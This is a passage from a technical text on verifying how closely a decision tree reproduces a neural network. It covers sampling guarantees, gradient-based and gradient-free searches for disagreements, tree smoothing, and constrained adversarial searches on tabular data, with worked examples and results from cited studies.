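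Ozaki and colleagues give an explicit formula for m in their Theorem 8, but its value can be too low. The proof in the preprint has to bound a quantity that grows with m, and it replaces m in that quantity with k/ε. Since k/ε is only a lower limit for m, the resulting condition doesn't guarantee the claim. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2025 has a different formula. Its proof omits the factor C(m, j), which makes m too small, and puts a factor ε^k on the wrong side of a fraction, which makes m larger. These two errors don't always cancel out. The table compares the formulas with the binomial bound, and its last row uses Ozaki and colleagues' count of 18^22 candidate trees.

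| Setting | Formula | Draws by the formula | Value of \|H\| · B | Draws needed |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1,000 trees, k = 1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 | Preprint | 1,161 | 0.109 | 1,245 |
| The same | Published | 1,522 | 0.004 | 1,245 |
| 18^22 trees, k = 15, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 | Published | 479 | 1.65 | 494 |

With 1,161 draws, the bound on the risk is more than twice the stated 5%. In the last row the bound is above 1, so it gives no guarantee, although 15 more draws would fix this. For k = 0, the published formula is the ordinary union bound and is correct.

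The theorem also assumes that one of the candidate trees matches the network exactly, which an axis-aligned tree rarely does on continuous inputs. The binomial bound holds without this assumption for any candidate that disagrees with the network on at most k sampled inputs, but if no tree matches exactly, the algorithm may not find such a candidate.

Ozaki and colleagues tried TREPAC on four language models of the BERT family, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. The sentences had the form "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", with five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations, and the tree predicted whether the model would choose "she" or "he". They accepted up to 20% disagreement, at 90% confidence. They used trees with 3 to 18 tests and values of k from 0 to 15, and in the published version the samples ranged from 132 to 479 sentences. Disagreement on the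 samples stayed below 20% for all four models, but reached zero only with the 18-test trees. The most frequent rule in the trees linked "nurse" to "she", and others linked "industrialist", "footballer" and "boxer" to "he". This agrees with earlier findings of gender bias in these models.

The template allows only 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 sentences, so it is also possible to test them all. Ozaki and colleagues did this for trees built from 409 draws and found a true disagreement of 0.9% to 5.6%, or about 3 to 20 sentences. The guarantee would have allowed up to 72. With so few possible sentences, testing them all is better than random sampling even for finding disagreements. If the models disagreed on a single sentence, 360 random draws would miss it 37% of the time, because they would repeat some sentences and skip others. Testing every sentence once would find it, and finding no disagreements would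 prove that the models agree on all 360.

### The guarantee depends on the distribution

All these bounds apply to the distribution that produced the draws. They limit disagreement under another distribution only if the two are similar enough. If no region is more than c times as likely in use as it was in the test, disagreement in use is at most c times ε. Suppose the inputs in the running example come uniformly from the quarter of the square where both features are above 0.5. Each part of that quarter is then four times as likely as under uniform draws from the whole square, and disagreement rises from 6.25% to 25%, the limit for c = 4. If the inputs all lie on the line x1 + x2 = 1.6, where fidelity was 25%, no such c exists, because a uniform draw from the square has probability zero of landing on a given line. No number of uniform draws from the square can therefore bound disagreement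 on that line.

As Burger's measurements showed, an average can hide a poor fit in a small region. A tree's leaves are natural regions to test separately. In the running example, disagreement is about 4% in leaf A, 17% in leaf B and zero in leaf C. If 410 draws in each of three leaves showed no disagreement, we could be 95% confident that disagreement is at most 1% in every leaf. That claim would still hold if the share of cases reaching each leaf changed, but not if the distribution of cases within a leaf changed.

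The guarantee holds because the tree is finished before sampling begins. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN draws extra inputs for individual branches while it is still growing the tree. Ozaki and colleagues point out that this changes the distribution of the sample, so their guarantee would need a new analysis. Inputs drawn inside a box may also be unrealistic, and making them realistic is a separate problem.

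### Disagreements gather near the decision boundary

A test on typical inputs can be very lenient, because most of them are easy. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, measured how much this matters for an image classifier. Their method explains why a network does or doesn't assign an image to one class, such as "school bus". It divides the image into recurring components, such as wheels or yellow panels, and gives whole-number points for the areas they cover. The resulting scorecard accepts the image if the points reach a fixed total. The scorecard replaces a small intermediate network that first learns the components. For comparison, Tredowicz and colleagues also fitted a decision tree with six tests to the same areas.

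They tested these copies on 4,000 random images, together with all the validation images that the classifier assigned to the class. They then repeated the test with images from the five classes most similar to that class in the classifier's final layer. The figures are averages over 20 randomly chosen classes, balanced so that images the classifier accepts and images it rejects count equally.

| Copy of the classifier | Fidelity against random images | Fidelity against the five nearest classes |
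|--|--|--|
| Intermediate network | 98.9% | 82.1% |
| Scorecard | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Decision tree | 97.6% | 84.1% |

The tree ranks last on random images and first on similar ones, so which copy looks best depends on the test images. Tredowicz and colleagues attribute the tree's advantage on similar images to its tests for the absence of a component, which the scorecard can't express. For beagles, whose nearest classes are mostly other hounds, the tree rejected 49% of the images that the classifier rejected, while the scorecard rejected only 16%.

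Agreement also fell as the classifier's margin approached zero. Tredowicz and colleagues measured this for the intermediate network on beagles and school buses. Among images that the classifier rejected, agreement was 99% to 100% for margins below −7, which covers most of the test set. It was 96% to 97% for margins between −7 and −5, and 51% to 80% between −5 and −3. The last two figures are rough because that range contained only 13 images for one class and 5 for the other, but the errors show the same pattern. In an average run, the intermediate network wrongly accepted 41 images as beagles, and 34 of them showed other dog breeds, which made up only about a ninth of the test set.

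Answers can therefore be mostly wrong in the cases people care about even when fidelity on random images is high. Tredowicz and colleagues estimate that if one image in a thousand were a beagle, the classifier would confirm only 9% of the images that the intermediate network accepts.

It therefore makes sense to take more of the draws near the boundary. In the running example, the band where x1 + x2 is between 1.4 and 1.6 covers 10% of the square, and the models disagree on 40% of the band. A draw from the band is more than six times as likely to be a counterexample as a draw from the whole square. With a real network, one can draw many inputs and keep only those where the network's two highest scores are close, but this becomes wasteful as the tree improves. For the tree with 249 leaves, every counterexample has x1 + x2 between 1.5 and 1.504, and only about one uniform draw in 500 lands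 in that strip.

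## Searching for disagreements by following gradients

Random sampling rarely finds a disagreement once the tree matches the network on almost all inputs. A gradient search instead changes an input step by step to make a disagreement more likely. The gradient of the network's score has one number per feature, which is how fast the score rises as that feature increases. Software for training networks can compute the gradient in about the time it takes to run the network a few times. Unlike random sampling, the search needs access to the network's weights.

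The tree is hard to search with gradients because its output is constant within each leaf, where the gradient is zero, and jumps at each threshold, where the gradient is undefined. One could instead use finite differences, which estimate a direction by changing each feature slightly and recording how the output changes. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how badly this can work. They attacked classifiers for phishing websites by looking for small changes to an input that flip the classifier's output. One classifier, an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, was right on 98.1% of unchanged inputs. A finite-difference attack left its accuracy at 98.0%, averaged over changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the helpful ones, lowered the average to 36.2%. Giving the finite-difference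 attack eight times as many queries, or ten times as many steps, made no difference on these data.

One way around the problem is to stay inside a single leaf, where the tree's answer is known, and follow only the network's gradient. The other is to replace the tree's hard tests with smooth ones and follow the gradients of both models.

### Searching inside one leaf

Suppose that the tree answers t in some leaf. The search lowers the network's margin for t,

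m(x) = s_t(x) − max s_j(x), over all classes j other than t,

where s_j is the network's score for class j. If m(x) drops below zero while x is still in the box, the network has switched to another class and the tree has not. The search goes as follows.

1. Choose a leaf and a starting point in its box, and run both models there in case they already disagree.
2. Compute the gradient of m at the current point.
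3. Move every feature by a fixed step in the direction that lowers m.
4. If a feature has left the box, put it back at the nearest limit.
5. Run the original network and the original tree on the new point. If they agree, go back to step 2.
6. If nothing turns up after a set number of steps, restart from another random point in the box. After a set number of restarts, go on to the next leaf.
7. After a success, take the segment between the counterexample and the last point where the models agreed. Halve it repeatedly, each time keeping the half whose ends differ, until the counterexample is close to the network's decision boundary.

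Step 3 uses only the sign of each number in the gradient, so a feature with a small effect moves as far as one with a large effect. Step 4 is simple because a box limits each feature separately, but whole-number features and relations between features need more care. According to *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, clipping like that in step 4 can harm some gradient methods, and Adam, which adapts the step size for every feature, often succeeds sooner than plain gradient steps.

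The halving in step 7 stays inside the leaf because both ends of the segment lie in the same box, and so does every point between them. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) ends with a similar short search that moves a successful input toward the boundary. A counterexample close to the boundary is useful because it shows where the network's answer changes, and so roughly where the tree needs a new threshold.

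### A run in leaf A

In the running example, let z = x1 + x2 − 1.5 be the value that enters the hidden unit. The network answers 1 exactly when z is above 0. The tree answers 0 in leaf A, so the search there should raise z. Both features have a gradient of 1 everywhere, and with steps of 0.2 the search runs like this:

| Step | Point | z | Network | Tree |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Start | (0.2, 0.3) | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
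| 1 | (0.4, 0.5) | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.7) | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.9) | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |

The third step would have led to (0.8, 0.9), but x1 may not exceed 0.75 in leaf A, so the search sets x1 to 0.75, which produces the counterexample. Without the box, the search would have stepped over the triangle where the models differ and landed on (0.8, 0.9), where both answer 1.

The halving starts with the segment from (0.6, 0.7) to (0.75, 0.9). At its midpoint, (0.675, 0.8), z is −0.025 and the models agree. The midpoint of the remaining half is (0.7125, 0.85), where z is 0.0625 and the models disagree. The search converges to (0.686, 0.814), and ten halvings shorten the segment from 0.25 to less than 0.00025.

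If gradient ascent continues, the next step leads to (0.75, 1), the counterexample with the largest margin in leaf A. The linear program found the same point.

The search can get stuck if it follows h, the network's actual score for class 1, instead of z. At (0.2, 0.3) the hidden unit is off, so h is zero and stays zero under any small change. The gradient is therefore zero, and the search doesn't move. A random restart in leaf A lands on a counterexample about 4% of the time, and everywhere else in the leaf the gradient is also zero. The search then amounts to random sampling and needs 71 starts for a 95% chance of finding one. When the search follows z, every start in leaf A reaches the counterexample at (0.75, 1) in at most five steps.

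### Smoothing the tree

A hard test such as "x1 above 0.75" has the value 0 or 1. Its smooth version is

σ((x1 − 0.75)/τ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)),

which rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the threshold. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how gradual the rise is. Multiplying the smooth tests along a path gives the weight of its leaf, and the smoothed tree's output is the weighted sum of the leaf values. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, and Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, smooth trained collections of trees in this way.

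The smoothed tree in the running example is

S(x) = σ((x1 − 0.75)/τ) · σ((x2 − 0.75)/τ),

and it answers 1 when S is above 0.5. To look for points where the network answers 1 and the tree 0, the search can raise z − S. It no longer has to stay in one leaf, only in the square. From (0.2, 0.3), with steps of 0.2, it goes to (0.4, 0.5), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.9) at all three temperatures in the table. Both original models answer 1 at the last of these points, and what happens next depends on the temperature.

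| Temperature | Gradient of z − S at (0.8, 0.9) | Next point | Outcome |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.01 | (0.34, 1.00) | (1, 1) | Stuck, with both models answering 1 |
| 0.1 | (−0.92, 0.07) | (0.6, 1) | Counterexample |
| 1 | (0.87, 0.87) | (1, 1) | Stuck, with a false alarm |

At 0.01 the smoothed tree is almost as flat as the original, and its gradient is too small to turn the search back from the corner. At 1 the tree is so smooth that it outputs 0 everywhere in the square. It therefore disagrees with the network at (1, 1), where the original tree agrees, so a counterexample can only be confirmed by running the original models.

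Castiglione and colleagues found the same trade-off. A temperature of 0.1 usually worked better than 0.001, but a temperature of 1 did poorly on a set of credit data because many inputs that fooled the smoothed trees did not fool the original ones. They chose the temperature by trying several. They also added noise to one randomly chosen feature at each step to help the search cross the nearly flat areas between thresholds. Lučić builds the check on the original model into the loss. The loss stays active until the original model's answer changes, but its gradient comes from the smooth copy.

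Smoothing makes it possible to search trees by following gradients. Castiglione and colleagues used it to attack a forest of 100 trees that predicts salaries, allowing each feature to move by up to 20 percentile points. The attack lowered the forest's accuracy from 77.6% to 7.1%, while random changes lowered it only to 43.7%. NES and GenAttack, which use only the model's outputs, did about as well, but the smoothed attack was more than ten times faster than NES and more than 100 times faster than GenAttack. On boosted trees trained on credit data, however, GenAttack was more effective, reducing accuracy to 25.4%, compared with 42.3% for the smoothed attack. All these attacks try to change the trees' answer, so the figures don't measure how well smoothing finds disagreements with a network.

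*Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact alternative that needs no temperature, by rewriting a tree with hard tests as a ReLU network. For a test with the value v, such as x1 − 0.75, the network has two units, ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). The score of a leaf is the sum of all these units except the ones that contradict a test on the leaf's own path. For the leaf that the input reaches, the omitted units are all zero, while for every other leaf at least one is positive, so the highest score marks the correct leaf unless the input lies exactly on a threshold. At (0.8, 0.9) in the running example, the best leaf for class 1 leads the best leaf for class 0 by 0.05, which is the distance from x1 to its threshold. Following the gradient to reduce this lead lowers x1, which is the right move. Panda and colleagues designed the encoding for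 training trees, but a search for disagreements could also use it.

For one readable tree, searching inside each leaf is simpler than smoothing the tree and has no temperature to tune. Smoothing makes more sense for a collection of trees, which has too many combinations of leaves to search one by one.

### From adversarial examples to disagreements

Taking sign steps and returning to the allowed set after each one is called projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used it to find adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies. The allowed set in that paper is a small box around one image. In the leaf search, it is the leaf's box, and the search compares the network's output with the tree's rather than with the correct class.

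In the same year, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, used gradients to look for inputs on which several networks disagree. Their search starts from an input that all the networks put in the same class c. For two networks with probabilities f_c and g_c for that class, it raises

f_c(x) − λ·g_c(x),

so that one network keeps its answer while the other is pushed away from it. The number λ balances the two aims. A further term switches on hidden units that earlier inputs left inactive, which is meant to make the disagreements more varied. Starting from 2,000 inputs for each of 15 networks, Pei and colleagues found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network.

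They also tested how well the search works on networks that are nearly the same. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained variants of it and counted the steps the search took to find the first disagreement.

| What differed | Amount | Average steps |
|--|--|--|
| Training images | 1 | None found in 1,000 |
| Training images | 100 | 616 |
| Training images | 10,000 | 257 |
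| Filters per layer | 1 | 70 |
| Filters per layer | 4 | 19 |
| Passes through the training data | 5 | 454 |
| Passes through the training data | 40 | 210 |

Correcting the tree repeatedly will cause the same trouble, because each correction leaves less disagreement to find. The number of disagreements is also a poor measure of success. Pei and colleagues point out that tiny changes to one input can produce many disagreements with a single cause. In the running example, we learn no more about the tree from a thousand counterexamples in leaf A's triangle than from one, so counting the leaves that contain a counterexample is a better measure.

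Recent methods still use gradients to search for disagreements. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two copies of one language model that store numbers with different precision. It uses the gradients of both copies to choose changes to the prompt, and compares the copies' behaviour after each change. Two other methods run such searches during training. *Model Annealing* (2026) starts at a random point near a training image and takes one large step, using only the signs of the gradient, toward inputs on which a network differs most from a stored earlier version of itself. *CARD* (2026) looks for altered inputs on which a large "teacher" network's prediction differs from the one a smaller "student" network made on the original input.

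Both training methods hold one model's prediction fixed while they compute the search direction. This is an approximation when both models are networks, because that prediction may change as the input moves, but it is exact for a tree as long as the input stays in the same leaf.

### Searching without gradients

Some searches use only the models' outputs, and they can work better than following gradients when the two models are very similar. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with copies whose weights had been rounded to a lower precision. Its search keeps a population of 1,000 noisy versions of an input. It preferentially selects those where a network's two highest scores are close, combines and mutates them, and stops when the two networks disagree. Given two minutes for each of 100 starting inputs, it found a disagreement for 82% to 100% of them, depending on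 the network and the amount of rounding, while DeepXplore found one for 0% to 21%. This is probably because DeepXplore follows the gradient of the difference between two networks, and the two gradients almost cancel out when the networks are nearly identical.

This search suits a tree because it needs only an answer from the tree, not scores. It assumes that disagreements lie where the network is unsure. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) supports this for rounded networks, where a small margin was a better sign of disagreement than other measures of uncertainty. But a tree can also disagree with the network where the network is confident. Suppose a tree wrongly answered 0 wherever both features are above 0.9. The network's margin for class 1 is at least 0.3 throughout that leaf, so a search for small margins would move away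 from it. The search inside each leaf would find the error at its starting point in that leaf.

Other methods differ mainly in what they change and what they reward.

- Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, repeatedly alter one input to increase the difference between two networks' outputs.
- *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) makes one altered input at a time and also rewards outputs that it has not seen before. It needs far fewer queries than DiffChaser.
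- *DiffGAN* (2024) and *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) vary the internal codes of an image generator instead of the pixels. The second found more disagreements, across more pairs of classes, than two earlier methods of this kind.

Attacks on trees can also search over combinations of leaves. An input to a collection of trees reaches one leaf in each tree, and this combination of leaves fixes the output. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) starts from an input that already fools the trees. It then repeatedly moves to a combination that differs in one leaf, still fools the trees and lies closer to the original input, until no such move is left.

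With a single tree, one change to an input may be enough to find a disagreement. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) alters an image until a student network changes its answer, and keeps the image if a trusted second network disagrees. A tree changes its answer at known thresholds, so finding such a change requires no search. At (0.8, 0.9), both models in the running example answer 1. Lowering x1 to 0.75 changes the tree's answer to 0 but not the network's, which gives a counterexample.

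On continuous inputs, almost any threshold that separates two classes yields a counterexample. The tree gives different answers for two points just either side of the threshold, while the network nearly always gives the same answer for both, so the two models disagree on one of the points. The exception is a threshold that coincides with the network's own boundary. Finding some disagreement is therefore easy on continuous inputs, which fits the earlier result that an axis-aligned tree can rarely match a network exactly. The gradient search is still needed to find a disagreement in a particular leaf, or one where the network's margin is large. It is also needed for whole-number features, because the network's answer may change between the same two neighbouring values as the tree's.

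### When the search misses a counterexample

A failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists, so *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, combines projected gradient descent with an exact solver. Many searches, however, fail for reasons that can be fixed.

Flat regions are the most obvious cause of a failed search. Following z instead of h was enough in the running example, but in a larger network no single hidden value decides the answer. One remedy is to give every ReLU unit a slight slope for negative inputs when computing gradients, but still check for disagreements with the original network. With a slope of 0.01, the gradient of h at (0.2, 0.3) becomes (0.01, 0.01), and sign steps then take the same path as before. Probabilities cause a similar problem. If the leading score is 20 above the other, the second class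 has a probability of about two in a billion, and a small change in the input hardly changes that probability, though it still changes the difference between the scores.

Thin leaves need smaller steps. In the tree with 249 leaves, most leaves are 0.004 wide, so a step of 0.2 moves x1 from one side of the box to the other. Making each feature's step a fraction of the box's width solves this. Thin leaves are a bigger problem for smoothing. Even at the centre of a strip 0.004 wide, a temperature of 0.1 gives the strip only about a quarter of the total weight. The strip gets more than half only if the temperature is below about 0.0023, and then the gradient is nearly zero a short distance away.

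Steps can also be too small. On network intrusion data, Rajhans and Khawarev compared ten small sign steps with a single step of the full permitted size. The single step left an average accuracy of 71.3%. Ten steps of 0.005 were weaker, leaving 77.6%, but ten steps of 0.1 were stronger and left 67.4%. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, while the permitted change went up to 0.3. This limit explains the weakness of small steps better than clipping, the cause Rajhans and Khawarev give. Ten steps beat the single step only once the step size reached 0.05, which let them cover the whole range.

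Restarts help when the outcome depends on the starting point. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) recommends them because a search can get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. The chance that every restart misses follows the same formula as for random draws. For the search that follows h in leaf A, all 20 restarts miss 43% of the time. In the tree with 249 leaves, a typical leaf near the middle of the sloping line is 0.004 wide and about 0.75 high. Counterexamples fill 0.27% of it, so following h would take more than 1,100 restarts for a 95% chance of finding one.

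A leaf can need many restarts even when most of them end with the same loss. In leaf A, most restarts that follow h end with a loss of zero, and the few exceptions are the counterexamples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that 100,000 restarts around an image ended with very similar losses, although at many different points. But those searches covered small neighbourhoods of images, whereas a leaf can stretch across most of the input space.

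The loss can be high at points where the two models agree. *Model Annealing* maximises a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, which suits its purpose in training. But a network that gives class 0 a probability of 0.99 and a smoothed tree that gives it 0.55 differ a lot and still give the same answer. A search for the largest difference may end at such a point and miss a counterexample where the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51. The margin avoids this problem because its sign determines the network's answer.

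With more than two classes, lowering the score s_t of the tree's class is not enough, since the other scores may fall with it. The margin compares s_t with the highest other score, but the class with that score at the starting point may not be the network's prediction anywhere in the leaf. It is safer to run a separate search for each other class j, lowering s_t − s_j each time. This multiplies the computation by the number of other classes, but it finds counterexamples that a search using only the current runner-up can miss.

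## Keeping the search to valid inputs

A counterexample has to be a valid input, so the choice of domain can determine the result of the check. Suppose that each feature in the running example may only be 0, 0.5 or 1, which leaves nine inputs. Both models output 1 at (1, 1). At (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), the features sum to exactly 1.5, so the hidden unit is zero and both models output 0. The other six inputs have smaller sums, and both models output 0 for them too. The network and the tree agree on all nine inputs, even though they disagree on 6.25% of the continuous square.

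The models disagree again on a finer scale. If both features are multiples of 0.25, there are 25 inputs, and the models disagree on (0.75, 1) and (1, 0.75). The result depends on how people record the two features, and neither model contains that information.

### Enforcing each kind of constraint

Ranges are the easiest constraints to enforce, because the gradient search already clips each feature to the limits of a leaf box. It only has to use the tighter of the leaf's limit and the domain's.

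For whole-number features, the search rounds the point it has found and then has to run both models again, because they may agree at the rounded point. On the three-value scale, every counterexample in leaf A's triangle rounds to (0.5, 1) or (1, 1), where the models agree. Rounding can also miss a valid counterexample nearby. The search in leaf A ended near (0.686, 0.814). If the features are multiples of 0.1, this rounds to (0.7, 0.8), where both models answer 0. But (0.7, 0.9), one step away, is a counterexample, so it makes sense to test neighbouring values too. If the search rounds after every step, a feature that moves by less than half a unit returns to its old value each time and never changes. The search can avoid this by keeping an unrounded copy of the point and rounding only for the test.

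A category such as marital status usually enters a network as several 0-1 features, one for each possible value, and exactly one must be 1. A gradient search that treats them as ordinary numbers may end with an invalid input, such as 0.5 for married and 0.5 for single. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding up each feature's gradients over all steps so far, then setting the feature with the largest total to 1 and the others to 0. If a category has only a few values, trying each in turn is simpler.

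An attacker can't change some features, such as those that the lender controls in a loan application. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) keeps these features at their starting values by setting their gradient to zero. A claim about all valid inputs also covers applicants with other values for these features, so a search for disagreements has to start from many different settings of them.

Relations between features are the hardest to enforce. In the loan data that Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, used, the instalment I depends on the loan L, the interest rate R and the number of payments T:

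I = L·R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If the search raises the loan to 11,000 and leaves the instalment unchanged, no lender could have produced the record. A repair step recomputes the instalment as 365.36.

Repair works when a formula determines one feature from the others. For other relations, Simonetto and colleagues add a penalty to the search's objective. The penalty for "a is at most b" is max(0, a − b), and for "a equals b" it is |a − b|. Penalties for several requirements add up, but if meeting any one of them is enough, only the smallest counts. A search for disagreements would minimise the sum of the penalties and the network's margin for the tree's class. Since the search may accept a small violation to lower the margin, the final point still needs an exact check against the requirements.

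Repair can also make a gradient search lower a score it is trying to raise. Suppose the score is 2t − a − b, where t is the total a + b, and the search starts at a = b = 1. A step of 0.1 increases t to 2.1 and lowers a and b to 0.9. Repair then resets t to 1.8, and the score falls from 2 to 1.8. The search should instead replace t with a + b before it computes the gradient. The score then becomes a + b, and the search correctly raises both a and b.

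Ben-Tov and colleagues use a solver for the last step. After the gradient search, the solver holds most features at their current values and looks for values of the rest that satisfy all the relations. A binary search keeps the number of features it can change small, because each further change makes the network's answer more likely to change back. In a search for disagreements, the tree also has to run again, since a repaired total may send the input to a different leaf.

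### Limits in the wrong units or from the wrong data

Networks usually receive rescaled features, and it is easy to clip these at the wrong values. Suppose valid ages run from 18 to 90 and the network receives (age − 40)/12. Clipping the rescaled age to between 0 and 1, as is usual for image pixels, leaves only ages 40 to 52, so the search misses any real counterexamples at other valid ages. Clipping it to between −3 and 3 allows ages 4 to 76, which admits false counterexamples below 18 and misses real ones above 76. The correct limits are −1.83 and 4.17. Rounding the rescaled age to a whole number is also a mistake, because whole numbers on that scale are 12 years apart. It is safest to search in the original units and treat the rescaling as the first layer of the network.

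Limits taken from training data can also hide disagreements. If no feature in a training sample for the running example exceeded 0.7, the sum could not exceed 1.4 within those limits, and the models would appear to agree everywhere. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sets the limits for its loan data this way, using the most extreme values in the training set. Burger shows that such limits can exclude possible inputs. Of the census records that LIME, a widely used explanation tool, generated internally, 5.3% lay outside the range of the training data, but only 0.2% broke a physical constraint, such as a working week of at most 168 hours.

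Relations learned from data carry the same risk. Ben-Tov and colleagues mine them automatically and measure their completeness and soundness. Completeness is the share of real records that satisfy the mined relations, so a search misses real counterexamples when it is low. Soundness is the share of deliberately corrupted records that violate the relations, and low soundness leads to false counterexamples. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) learn a weighted sum of sensor readings that stays near zero during normal operation of a water plant, then require it to be at most one standard deviation above its average. If the sum follows a bell curve, a search limited this way would exclude about 16% of normal readings.

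### Writing the constraints for a solver

A solver needs the same constraints as equations and inequalities.

| Constraint | In a gradient search | For a solver |
|--|--|--|
| Range | Clip | lower ≤ x ≤ upper |
| Whole number | Round and test again | x is an integer variable |
| Category with k values | Keep exactly one feature on | c₁ + … + c_k = 1, each 0 or 1 |
| Fixed feature | Set its gradient to zero | x = its given value |
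| Total | Recompute it from its parts | t = a + b |
| If count a is positive, so is count b | Add a penalty or raise b to 1 | a ≤ M·b, where M is the largest possible a |

The last row covers rules such as the requirement, in a phishing dataset, that a web address containing "http" must also contain a slash. With integer variables, a linear program becomes a mixed-integer program, which can take much longer to solve.

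For the nine-point example, write x1 = k1/2 and x2 = k2/2, where k1 and k2 are whole numbers from 0 to 2. In leaf A, x1 is at most 0.75, so k1 is at most 1, and the largest value of x1 + x2 − 1.5 is 0. The network answers 1 only when this value is above 0, so leaf A contains no counterexample. By symmetry, neither does leaf B. Leaf C contains only (1, 1), so the solver proves agreement. Without the whole-number requirement, it would return (0.75, 1), a false counterexample.

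A linear solver can't handle the loan formula directly. But for any fixed interest rate and number of payments, the instalment is proportional to the loan, so one can solve a separate program for each combination if there are few enough. One can also replace the formula with looser linear limits. If the domain description is too loose, a proof still covers every valid input, but any counterexample needs checking against the exact constraints. If it is too tight, every counterexample is valid, but a proof doesn't cover some valid inputs.

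### How well constrained searches work

Most of the evidence comes from attacks on networks that classify tabular data. In 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues tried to get a lending network to accept applications it had rejected, and a security network to pass botnet traffic it had detected. The table shows how often each attack fooled the network, and how often it did so with an input that met every constraint.

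| Attack | Loans, fooled | Loans, fooled and valid | Botnet, fooled | Botnet, fooled and valid |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Projected gradient descent | 22.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, then repair by a solver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD (gradient with penalties) | 22.0% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 (evolutionary search) | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

Repairing the botnet inputs with a solver made them all valid, but none of them still fooled the network. In the nine-point example, rounding likewise makes the input valid but removes the disagreement. C-PGD fails on the botnet data because 360 relations pull the search in conflicting directions. MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients. It starts with copies of a real record, which is valid by definition, then mutates and combines them. It selects for a change in the network's output, closeness to the original and low penalties.

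Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy partly fixed the poor results for gradients with an improved gradient attack, CAPGD. It halves its step size when progress stalls, carries over part of the previous move, and repairs the input after every step. It starts both from the original record and from a random point nearby. The researchers then combined it with MoEvA2, which runs only where CAPGD fails. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, TabNet, on the class under attack. An invalid input counts as a failed attack, so lower accuracy means more successful valid attacks.

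| Data | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | CAPGD, then MoEvA2 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 11.0% |
| Loans | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Intensive-care survival | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

Removing the repair after each step of CAPGD raised accuracy on the loan data from 6.3% to 30.4% but hardly changed it on the other three data sets, probably because repair acts only on features that a formula determines. On the botnet data, no gradient attack had any effect, and two of the five types of network also withstood the combined attack.

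An attack that ignores constraints is a poor substitute for one that respects them. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared the two kinds of attack in *TabularBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 networks. Under standard training, a network's resistance to one kind was unrelated to its resistance to the other. They also found only five public data sets with real applications, two classes and usable relations between features, which suggests that people rarely write such relations down.

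Nishad and colleagues' newer method, CAPx, gives each constraint its own penalty weight and keeps raising that weight while the search violates the constraint. The table shows how often each attack found a valid input that fooled the network within 300 steps.

| Data | Gradient descent without constraints | MoEvA2 | CAPx |
|--|--|--|--|
| Loans | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% |
| Network intrusions | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% |
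| Medical devices | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| Water treatment | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| Water distribution | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% |

CAPx's advantage depends on the computing budget. With 625 steps and ten times the population, MoEvA2 overtook CAPx on loans, by 69.4% to 56.6%, and came within about a percentage point of it on the other data. Each of its steps then took 6 to about 100 times as long.

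These rates don't predict how often a search for disagreements will succeed, because the attacks stay close to a real record and don't have to keep a tree's answer fixed. The causes of failure are likely to be the same, though, so the search should enforce the constraints at every step and have a method without gradients to fall back on when there are many relations.

### Restricting the search to likely inputs

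An input can satisfy every constraint and still be unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with four doctorates. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, describe a simple way to generate more typical inputs. They use it to grow trees that copy other models, but it is also suitable for checking a finished tree. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the data as several overlapping clusters. Each cluster j has a weight φ_j and, for every feature i, a bell curve with mean μ_ji and standard deviation σ_ji.

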